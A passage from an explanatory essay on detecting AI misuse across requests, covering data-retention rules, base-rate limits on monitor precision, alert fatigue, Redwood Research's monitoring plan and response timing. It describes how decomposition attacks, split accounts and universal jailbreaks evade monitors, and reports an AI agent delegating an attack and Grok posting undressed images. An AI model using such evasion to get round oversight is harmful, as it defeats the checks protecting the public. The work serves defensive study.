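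Stolen accounts are harder to spot. The attacker inherits an honest customer's good record, and each request may be one that this customer could have made. The sign of theft is a change in how the account is used. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, and then the monitor has to link them before it can find a pattern.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) broke harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps. These attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The researchers then added a small model that judged each new step together with all the earlier ones. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%, and it remained effective when they mixed in unrelated harmless tasks. The result is encouraging because the monitor was cheap to run and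 needed no special training. But it received all the steps as one ordered sequence, whereas a real provider first has to work out which requests, out of millions, belong together.

Attackers already spread their work across several agents and sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation targeting roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in September. In that operation, an AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

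Logs that are kept only briefly can also miss much of a long project. Anthropic's 2025 report assumes that someone without expertise who wanted to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That is far fewer answers than the hundreds or thousands in Redwood Research's argument. If the project runs for four months, a 30-day log never contains more than about a quarter of it. Flagged material is stored longer, but that helps only if something from the early months was flagged. No provider's log includes the questions the same person asked a competitor's model.

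### The 30-day rule and the privacy objection

To monitor across requests, the provider must also store conversations that look harmless, because it can't know in advance which ones will matter. Many business customers had contracts that forbade this storage, an arrangement known as zero data retention. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for their own users' conduct. Its automated checks for them used to judge each interaction separately, so they could miss misuse spread over many requests.

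Anthropic closed this gap for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 with a rule that it keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule first applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* it now also applies to version 5.2 of both. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

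The analyst firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and so did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test and did not want its secret questions on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but defended it as necessary for studying jailbreaks and limiting the damage from them.

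The simplest privacy objection is that stored data can leak or end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order came in a copyright suit by The New York Times. According to OpenAI, it did not affect zero-retention customers, because the company had none of their data. For a law firm or a hospital, a provider's promise not to misuse stored records is much weaker protection than the provider not storing any.

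The article also objects to letting the provider decide what counts as unsafe, since that decision can expose a confidential conversation to the provider's staff. Neither company had published its criteria or an independent audit.

Anthropic replies that it tightly restricts access. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one under controlled conditions, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. These controls address the fear that staff will read conversations idly or carelessly, but they don't protect against court orders, and customers have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the controls work.

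### Storage under the customer's control

Both companies then looked for a way to monitor activity across requests without holding readable records themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Automated systems examine related interactions together, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

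The consulting firm Convective read the technical guide after the rollout began in September. According to its *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the system saves an interaction if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The encrypted text is kept in the customer's storage for 30 days, and OpenAI keeps only an index. This form of "zero retention" therefore still leaves records, but the customer holds them. The records may also be incomplete, because if an attacker splits the work so that no single request looks suspicious, they will include only the parts that the sampling rule selected.

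Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, says that the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules restrict who may see certain documents. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and alerts the customer's security team if it finds a suspicious pattern. Pogorelec reports that the system entered public beta in November and that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers.

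While Anthropic built the system, it let eligible customers use the Fable models for internal business purposes with no retention. For some months it therefore accepted the blind spot that had led it to introduce the rule, presumably because it considered known companies a small risk.

Sending the alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen an employee's credentials, because the customer can investigate better than Anthropic could. But if the customer is the attacker, it learns from the alerts that the monitor has flagged its activity. Anthropic protects against this mainly by choosing which organisations are eligible. OpenAI receives a signal of its own and can act on it, but its staff can't open the conversation to check whether the alarm was false, so the customer has to share the content to clear itself.

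| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What the provider's staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenAI developer account | With OpenAI, up to 30 days | The content, if they review it |
| Original zero retention | Discarded after each request | The result of each separate check |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The content, mainly after a flag |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Category and severity of an alert |
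| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer, if it chooses | No conversation content |
| Downloaded model | With whoever runs it | Nothing |

These designs address part of the privacy objection, because a curious employee or a thief who broke into the provider's systems would find less. But software still has to decrypt conversations to scan them, so the provider's systems can read the data even though its staff cannot. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had said whether a lawsuit against the provider could reach logs on a customer's servers.

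*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation would then let the customer verify which program is running there, instead of relying on a written policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider must change its monitor whenever attackers change their methods, and the customer would have to check the new program each time.

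### Models outside the provider's reach

Monitoring weakens further when another company operates the model. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, the cloud company runs the new safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. An attacker with accounts at both Amazon and Google would leave part of the evidence with each company, and probably no one could combine it.

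Developers are even less able to detect and respond to misuse when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer receives no logs, has no account to suspend and can't recall the copies. A company that hosts such a model can still monitor its own customers, for instance with gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that OpenAI released for this purpose, but people who want to hide their use can avoid hosts that monitor. If a private model's weights were stolen, its developer would be equally unable to monitor or stop use of the copies. Anthropic's 2025 report names such theft as one route to misuse, though an unlikely one.

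Refusal works little better when a model's weights are released, because users can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to comply. Released models also limit detect-and-respond at companies that never release their weights. Once a downloadable model is good enough for a particular kind of attack, a user whom the provider catches can switch to that model and continue unobserved.

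## How accurate detection has to be

A provider that can see every conversation still has to find a few harmful ones among millions of harmless ones. The share of reviewers' time spent on real cases depends on the monitor's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes can have very low precision if misuse is rare enough.

### The base-rate problem

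Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He argued that the main limit on such a system was its false alarm rate, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with the example of a medical test. Suppose the test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate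 fallacy.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let b be the base rate, here the share of conversations that are harmful. Let d be the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Harmful conversations that the monitor flags make up a share b × d of all traffic, and harmless ones that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the harmful part of the total:

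precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision reaches one half only if the false positive rate f is no higher than about b × d. For the same precision and the same d, a provider looking for misuse that is ten times rarer needs a false positive rate ten times lower.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers logged about 100,000 events a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting one event. Even if the system caught both, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, though a few came close.

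Suppose an AI provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, reviewers would receive 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be real.

A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each alert and spends six hours a day on them can handle 36 alerts a day. The provider then needs 280 reviewers on duty every day, or about 390 employees working five days a week. Each would come across a real case about once every three working days. If fifteen seconds per alert were enough, as O'Gara assumed for a single query, seven reviewers on duty would be enough. But reviewers have to judge dual-use requests in context, and they can seldom do that so quickly.

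| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 280 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 281 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 30 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 100 | 33% | 4 |

Catching every harmful conversation would hardly change the reviewers' work. To raise precision to one half, the provider has to cut the false positive rate to about 0.00095%, or one harmless conversation in 105,000. The easiest way is to flag only the most suspicious conversations, but then the monitor misses more of the harmful ones, as in the last row. Axelsson illustrates the opposite choice, flagging more broadly, with the rule that everyone with a large red nose is a clown. This rule identifies every clown but also mistakes Rudolph the reindeer for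 one.

The figure of 100 harmful conversations is an assumption, and the monitor's precision depends heavily on it. A provider can't easily measure the real number because it doesn't know what its monitor misses. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, which is more plausible for petty fraud than for biological weapons, the same monitor would have a precision of 49%. A monitor that works well for common misuse can therefore be nearly useless for rare, catastrophic misuse. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe for Fable 5 has a false positive rate of 1%, so it would raise about 100,000 false alerts a day on this traffic and could serve only as a first filter.

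The low base rate helps the provider with conversations that the monitor doesn't flag, since only five of the nearly 10 million in the example are harmful. Axelsson was not concerned about the equivalent figure for networks. The figure for conversations is less reassuring if one of those five could contribute to a catastrophe.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. He relied on research on operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also mentioned old advice that intruders should attack while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then accustomed to false alarms.

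Large organisations now have a security operations centre, a team that watches alerts from many detection tools and decides which to investigate. Too many false alerts can wear these analysts down until they miss real attacks, a problem known as alert fatigue.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the usual example, the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A $1.6 million detection tool that Target had installed months earlier found the attackers' malware. Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many security operations centres do the same because they fear a false alarm will interrupt the business.

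Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. A lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

The interviews showed that most of the supposed false positives in this figure were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For instance, a tool might report an outdated version of Java on a network whose owner has decided to keep it. Other alarms came from badly written rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers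 use to delete data.

AI providers get false alarms from both badly written rules and benign triggers. A classifier that flags any mention of a pathogen has a badly written rule, which better training can fix. A vaccine researcher's question about how to grow a pathogen is a benign trigger, and even a more accurate classifier will flag it unless the provider knows who is asking.

The interview study was small, and managers helped choose who took part. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the problem directly in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, comparing 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois with the security team's reports on successful attacks. The nine-member team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts analysed had any connection with a successful attack.

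For the last two years of the data, the researchers also investigated why the alerts had occurred. At least 49% had benign triggers, such as scans the centre had ordered. Another 27% came from real attacks that failed. Even with help from the centre's analysts, the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

Automatic rules handled about 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,000 a day. If all nine members had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had about twenty seconds per alert. Investigating an actual attack took 53 days on average.

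The network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks during the period. Users noticed two of these, and other tools or outside parties found the rest. A high volume of alerts therefore didn't guarantee good coverage. The team did catch someone using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, although this set off only one of that day's 24,921 alerts. Yang and colleagues warn that a single research centre with an unusually open network may not be typical.

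*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts who can't keep up with alerts suppress whole categories of them, skim for those that a tool has rated severe, or rely too heavily on the tool's rating. Each habit creates a blind spot that a skilled attacker can use. There seem to be no comparable public studies of reviewers at AI companies, but they do similar work, and nothing about it suggests that they would avoid these habits.

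### Giving reviewers fewer and better alerts

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies on using AI to reduce this burden. The methods filter out harmless alerts, rank the rest, combine related ones, or use a language model to help investigate. Only a few studies tested a method in a working security centre, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks.

Providers can filter alerts by using monitors in two stages, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their real-time classifiers. If a second monitor in the running example keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers get about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. Precision rises from under 1% to 46%, and about five reviewers can do the work. But the provider misses nine or ten more harmful conversations a day.

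However, the harmless conversations that reach the second monitor are ones the first monitor has already flagged, so they are harder to classify correctly than ordinary traffic. A developer who measured the second monitor's false positive rate on ordinary traffic would get too low a figure. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless conversations it received, reviewers would face 2,000 false alerts a day and precision would fall to 4%.

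Because reviewers can't read every alert, ranking puts the most suspicious ones at the top. Security teams often do this with risk-based alerting, in which an alert scores higher if other alerts affect the same user or machine at about the same time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic mean little separately, but together on one machine within a day they may indicate malware. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of the method. The scores combined the alert's severity with the number and variety of nearby alerts, how rare the alert type was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals, as harmless automated tasks tend to do.

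They tested the scores on eight sets of alerts, mostly from artificial test networks. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It averaged 92%, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and 50% for no ranking. This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training data and almost no computing power, but rare misuse would remain hard to find. With 10,000 false alerts, a 92% chance means that a true alert ranks below about 800 of them on average.

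The provider can also group alerts by account, so that the reviewer judges a user instead of a single conversation. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 2 million accounts with five each, and the 100 harmful ones come from ten offenders with ten each. The provider reviews only accounts that the monitor flags at least twice in a day. If the monitor's mistakes are random, about 20 innocent accounts get at least two flags, and so do practically all ten offenders. About a third of the reviewed accounts then belong to offenders, and one reviewer can read them all. Even if the monitor detected only half of the harmful conversations, it would have a 99% chance of flagging any given offender at least twice.

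In practice, false positives aren't random, and a virologist whose ordinary work resembles a weapons project will be flagged repeatedly. Grouping flags by user removes the accidental false positives, but it leaves legitimate users like this virologist and may make them look more suspicious than before.

*Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that grouped alerts from four detection systems by employee and day at a company with more than 50,000 employees. A machine-learning model then flagged the days that looked like an attack. The company's analysts estimated that they could handle about five additional false positives a day. In regular use, the system typically produced two or three alerts a day.

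The accuracy figures overstate the detection model's performance. It found all 592 attacks in one test with only two false positives, but nearly all of those attacks were artificial variations on 12 real samples from exercises by the company's red team, and the model had trained on other variations of the same samples. In a separate test with no artificial data, the red team attacked one computer for four days. The model detected the attack on the third and fourth days but missed it on the first two, when the attackers were only looking around quietly. A patient user could likewise go undetected while asking an AI model harmless-looking preparatory questions.

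A provider that groups alerts must also decide how many flags to wait for. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are so rare that even when a good system flags a user, the chance that the user is a hacker may not exceed 50%. Responding to every signal is costly, but ignoring signals makes the system pointless, so the paper analyses "waiting-time policies", rules about when to act on a signal. Waiting improves the evidence but gives a real offender more time.

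The newest remedy is to let a language model investigate each alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models alerts from two public datasets and asked which ones were real attacks. On one dataset, GPT-5 was right about 97.1% of the alerts, but the test had only 35. GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alerts and found four of the five attacks. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found four of the five attacks, but it mistook three of the 30 false alerts for attacks. At that rate, reviewers would still receive 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts in the running example.

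Both models date from 2025, and current ones are probably better at this. The same study found that the much weaker GPT-4o-mini dismissed fewer than half of the false alerts in that dataset. But tests in which one alert in seven is real can't show how a model performs when only one in a hundred or one in ten thousand is real. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a more realistic setting, in which an AI agent starts from one alert and searches a live system of logs for evidence, as an analyst would. It notes that earlier automated tools had not reliably reduced both missed attacks and needless escalations.

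### Why a weak monitor may be enough

All of these remedies are meant to improve the alerts. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right that an offender needs hundreds of answers, a provider may be able to manage with poor alerts.

Their plan against biological weapons, written for Redwood Research, first reduces the traffic that needs close attention. The developer removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model and checks that the model has little knowledge of the subject. People who need help with biology use a separate service, whose model was trained on the removed material. These users must prove their identity, for example with a passport, which makes it hard to hold several accounts and lets the police find anyone who attempts a crime. The service might cost five times as much as the ordinary one, which discourages unnecessary use and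 pays for the monitoring.

The model on this service should refuse to help with weapons, but the plan doesn't depend on that. The main defence is a varied group of monitors. One might be as capable as the model and another much weaker. They might also read different things, such as only the request, only the answer, a paraphrase, or a text with random parts missing. A monitor that sees less is worse at detecting ordinary misuse, but harder for an attacker to deceive. To save money, the provider can run a random selection of the monitors on each request.

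Biology experts then read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 1% or 0.1% of the total, and preferably a few from every user. If they find evidence of weapons work, the provider permanently bans the user, reports him to the FBI and considers suing him. It also bans people who try to jailbreak the service, even if they have not yet asked for anything dangerous.

The separate biology service makes the base-rate problem manageable. On a service with 10 million requests a day, experts reviewing 0.1% of them would have to read 10,000. If the biology service receives 100,000 requests a day, the same share is 100, which three people can read at ten minutes each. Precision may still be very low, but the experts would have time to read the false alerts.

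Redwood Research then calculates how good the monitors have to be. Suppose they flag 0.1% of harmless requests and, against a competent attacker, only 5% of harmful ones. The chance that an attacker escapes once is 0.95. If each request is an independent trial, the chance of being caught at least once in n requests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose monitors have an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmful request, and one flag is enough to stop an attacker. If a project takes 100 harmful requests, 99.4% of attackers would be stopped before completing it, and about half of all attackers would be flagged by their fourteenth request.

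| Chance of detection per request | 1 request | 10 requests | 30 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who needs only one request gives the monitor only one chance to detect the misuse, and one who needs ten is still more likely to escape than not. A provider that expects such short projects needs to either use a far better monitor or refuse requests upfront.

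### Where the calculation can fail

The formula assumes that a flag leads to discovery. But in the plan, a person still has to recognise the harmful request among hundreds of innocent ones, the kind of work that tires analysts in security centres. If the experts recognise only half of the harmful requests they read, the chance of detection falls to 2.5% per request and 92% over 100 requests. The expected share of attackers who succeed rises from about one in 170 to one in 13.

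The assumption that each request has an independent chance of detection is more serious. An attacker who finds a disguise that deceives every monitor will use it for every request, so the hundredth is no more likely to expose him than the first. The same average detection rate of 5% can therefore lead to very different results. If each harmful request has a 5% chance of detection, the provider catches 99.4% of attackers who make 100 requests. If 5% of attackers are careless and always trigger the monitors while the other 95% have a perfect disguise, it catches only 5% of attackers, however many requests they make. Real attackers presumably fall somewhere in between. If one in five had a perfect disguise and the rest faced a 5% chance of detection per request, the provider would catch about 80% after 100 requests each.

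Redwood Research acknowledged that the plan would fail against someone who could consistently deceive both the model and the monitors. It argued that this would be hard because the monitors differ and attackers can't practise without being banned after a few failed attempts. The monitors are also selected at random, so the same disguise may face a different combination each time. Redwood proposed a test in which several red teams, each with experts in biology and in language models, would try to get answers to about 50 varied questions about biological weapons. The teams would know the general design and could practise on a copy built from openly available models. The plan would pass only if each team would very probably have been caught.

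O'Gara objected that attackers can trick monitors too. Attacks on detection systems often succeeded in 50% to 100% of attempts, and if monitors were unreliable, people would have to read more of the traffic. As an extreme case, O'Gara estimated that having people check every Google search, at one cent each, would cost $30 billion a year, or about two-thirds of the search business's profit.

Greenblatt replied that those success rates probably came from attackers who could keep trying until something worked. The rates also matter less than they seem to, because an attacker who deceives the monitors 95% of the time is still caught on 5% of requests, which is the detection rate the plan assumes. O'Gara answered that other researchers had achieved similar success rates against models such as Claude, which already had several layers of defence. But as far as O'Gara knew, Claude's developer did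 not ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan, which would probably help a lot.

By the end of the exchange, O'Gara and Greenblatt were fairly close to agreement. O'Gara thought that models of the time could probably detect 5% of dangerous requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but worried that new attacks would make this harder, especially for models that accept images. Greenblatt replied that in biology a monitor can ignore the images and judge the text of the answer. O'Gara still thought that such hypothetical figures could settle little while no one had publicly built or tested these defences.

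Later experience supports both of them. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 78% for the Fable 5 monitor is far above 5%, although that monitor has ten times the false positive rate Redwood assumed, and the figure doesn't come from determined attackers. But experts have found universal jailbreaks even for strong classifiers, and such a jailbreak causes the correlated failures that the formula leaves out. A provider should therefore care less about its monitors' average detection rate than about whether any single attack method can reduce that rate to zero.

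The calculation also considers only one attacker. If 200 people each tried to complete a project of 100 requests, we would expect about 1.2 of them to succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be about 70%. For this case, Redwood Research proposed that once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the model, the provider must either close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable, for instance by paying for more human review.

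If the attempts come one after another and the 99.4% figure is right, this rule works well. The chance that someone succeeds before the provider has caught four others is only about 2%. The rule works less well if many people try at the same time, because several may finish before the investigations begin. If a perfect disguise is circulating, the rule may never take effect, since it counts only the people the monitors caught.

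A ban also has to keep the offender out. If the chance of detection is 5% per request, an attacker gets caught about once every 20 requests. Someone who can open a new account after each ban needs about five extra accounts to complete 100 requests, and he keeps what he has learned. Passport checks are therefore essential to the plan for biology, and stolen or borrowed identities would weaken it.

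For cybercrime, Redwood Research expected that a provider might not be able to require identification, because hacking skills are part of the main model, which everybody uses. Cheap monitors would check every request, more expensive ones would check a sample and anything suspicious, and people might audit 0.01% of requests. At 10 million requests a day, that would mean 1,000 daily audits, which would take about 28 reviewers. Bans would do little without identity checks, so the provider would estimate the total damage and introduce the checks if it became too high. Redwood thought a provider could miss quite a few criminal requests. It roughly estimated that keeping the damage below $100 million might require missing no more than 100,000 of them, or about $1,000 in damage per request.

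No such allowance exists for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and attackers are likely to need fewer answers to build one as models improve. A model that only matches a human expert has to guide an amateur through many steps, but one that surpasses the experts might solve the hardest problem in a few answers. Monitors that detect 5% of harmful requests would catch 99.4% of attackers who each send 100 of them, but would have to detect about 40% to catch the same share of attackers who each send ten.

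## How the speed of harm limits a late response

Those calculations count requests, but a provider also needs time to stop an attacker. Suppose a monitor flags an attacker on the fourteenth of the 100 requests he needs. If he sends one request a day, the provider has 86 days to act. If he uses a program that sends two requests a second, the provider has only 43 seconds, and no reviewer will have opened the alert by then.

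### Protection measured in time

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, turned this problem into a rule in his book *Time Based Security* (1999). A defence holds if

P > D + R

where P is the time that the protection delays an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react to it.

Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks it, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second. The robbers assume that the police will need about two minutes to take the call, check it and send a car. D + R is 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls the exposure time, and the owner has to ask how much the robbers can carry off in that time.

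Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long their protections will hold. Suppose a network detects an attack in ten seconds. It then takes two minutes to alert someone, five for that person to get to a computer, and two to fix the problem, so the attacker has had nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau notes that the alert alone has sometimes taken as long as 64 hours, roughly the time from Friday evening to Monday morning.

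Fast detection can't make up for a slow reaction. In February 2014 a pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight, told ground control and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force did not escort the plane, because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

For an AI model, upfront refusal provides the protection time. The classifiers in Anthropic's public demonstration held for five days, so by Schwartau's rule, a provider using them would have to detect and stop an attacker sooner than that.

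### Two clocks for AI misuse

Unlike the robber, a user of an AI model can get the answers he needs and do the harm weeks later, so it helps to split the time to harm into two parts. The first, the access clock, runs for as long as the offender still needs the model. The second, the harm clock, runs from the last answer he needs until the damage is irreversible.

If the provider detects the misuse and bans the offender while he still needs the AI system, the ban interrupts his work. If he no longer needs the system but the harm has not yet happened, a ban won't stop him, and someone outside the provider has to act, such as the police, a bank or the company under attack. The provider can warn them, but they need time to read the warning, believe it and act on it, which delays the response. Once the harm has also happened, a response can only help to catch the offender, limit further damage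 and protect other people.

A weapons case from 2026 shows how users can become less dependent on a model before they are banned. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group of engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. They still needed the model then, but by the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a set of simulation tools that worked without it, so they lost less than they would have from an earlier ban.

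The access clock may also stop on the day of the ban itself, if another model can do the remaining work.

Many offenders harm one victim after another, and each victim has a separate pair of clocks. A response that is too late for the first victims can still protect later ones. If an operation would do the same amount of harm every day for T days, a lasting ban prevents this share of the total:

share prevented = 1 − (D + R) / T

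Suppose a scam would run for a year, and the provider takes 30 days to detect it and one more to shut it down. The ban prevents 92% of the harm. But if the scammer returns three days after each ban and takes as long to catch each time, he is active on 31 of every 34 days, and the bans prevent about 9%. If the harm comes from a single irreversible act, a response prevents all of it or none, depending on whether it comes in time.

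Automated attacks leave so little time that the provider may have to act before anyone has reviewed the case. Redwood Research suggested pausing users who have many requests waiting for human review. A pause lets the provider respond sooner without committing to a ban, but an honest customer whose software stops for a day may find it little different from a ban.

### How the clocks differ between harms

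The durations below are rough judgements, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Harm | How long the offender needs the model | From the last answer to irreversible harm | What a late response can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people or children | Seconds | None, or until someone shares the image | More images and some of the sharing |
| Help with violence or self-harm | Minutes to months, often not at all | Minutes to months | The act, if someone reaches the person in time |
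| Computer intrusion | Hours per victim, weeks per campaign | Minutes to months | Attacks on later victims and some uses of stolen data |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | As long as the campaign runs | Short for each victim | Much of the total, if the offender stays out |
| Biological weapons | Probably weeks or months, possibly much less | Probably months of laboratory work | The attack, if the authorities act before it |

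A model can make an image in seconds from a single request. When the image is sexual and shows a child, making it is already the harm, so a late response can't prevent it. With sexual images of adults, people disagree about whether the harm begins when someone makes the image without consent or when someone shares it. If it begins with sharing, there is time to respond after the image is made, but it may be only a minute.

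In the Grok episode of January 2026, there was no time to respond before the harm occurred. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

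Anyone on X could see the images, so they were easy to detect. The response still took about two weeks and could only prevent new ones. Platforms can use hash matching to block copies of an image they know about, but they can't delete copies that people have saved. Few people have an honest reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so refusing these requests upfront would have done little harm to legitimate users.

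Violence and self-harm are much less predictable. A person may ask a single question and act the same night, or talk to the model for months and never act. Someone planning an attack often needs nothing from the model that he couldn't find elsewhere, and in that case a ban prevents little. But months can pass before the attack, as they did between OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the shooting in Canada. That delay leaves time to intervene, but only for people who can reach the person.

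For a user at risk of suicide, a ban may do harm by cutting off a conversation the person was relying on. The provider has to respond with help, and the best time to offer it is during the conversation. Experts dispute how certain a provider should be before it involves the police, since most people who talk about violence never commit it.

### Computer intrusion: faster attacks, longer stays

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

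Some intruders stay far longer. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), cases involving a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they discover such a break-in, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in. Victims detected the break-in themselves in 52% of all cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, usually to demand money.

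Attackers also get more done in their first hours. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time a criminal takes to move from the first machine he enters to others on the network. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data within four minutes.

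Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or locks the victim's files. Mandiant also found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations.

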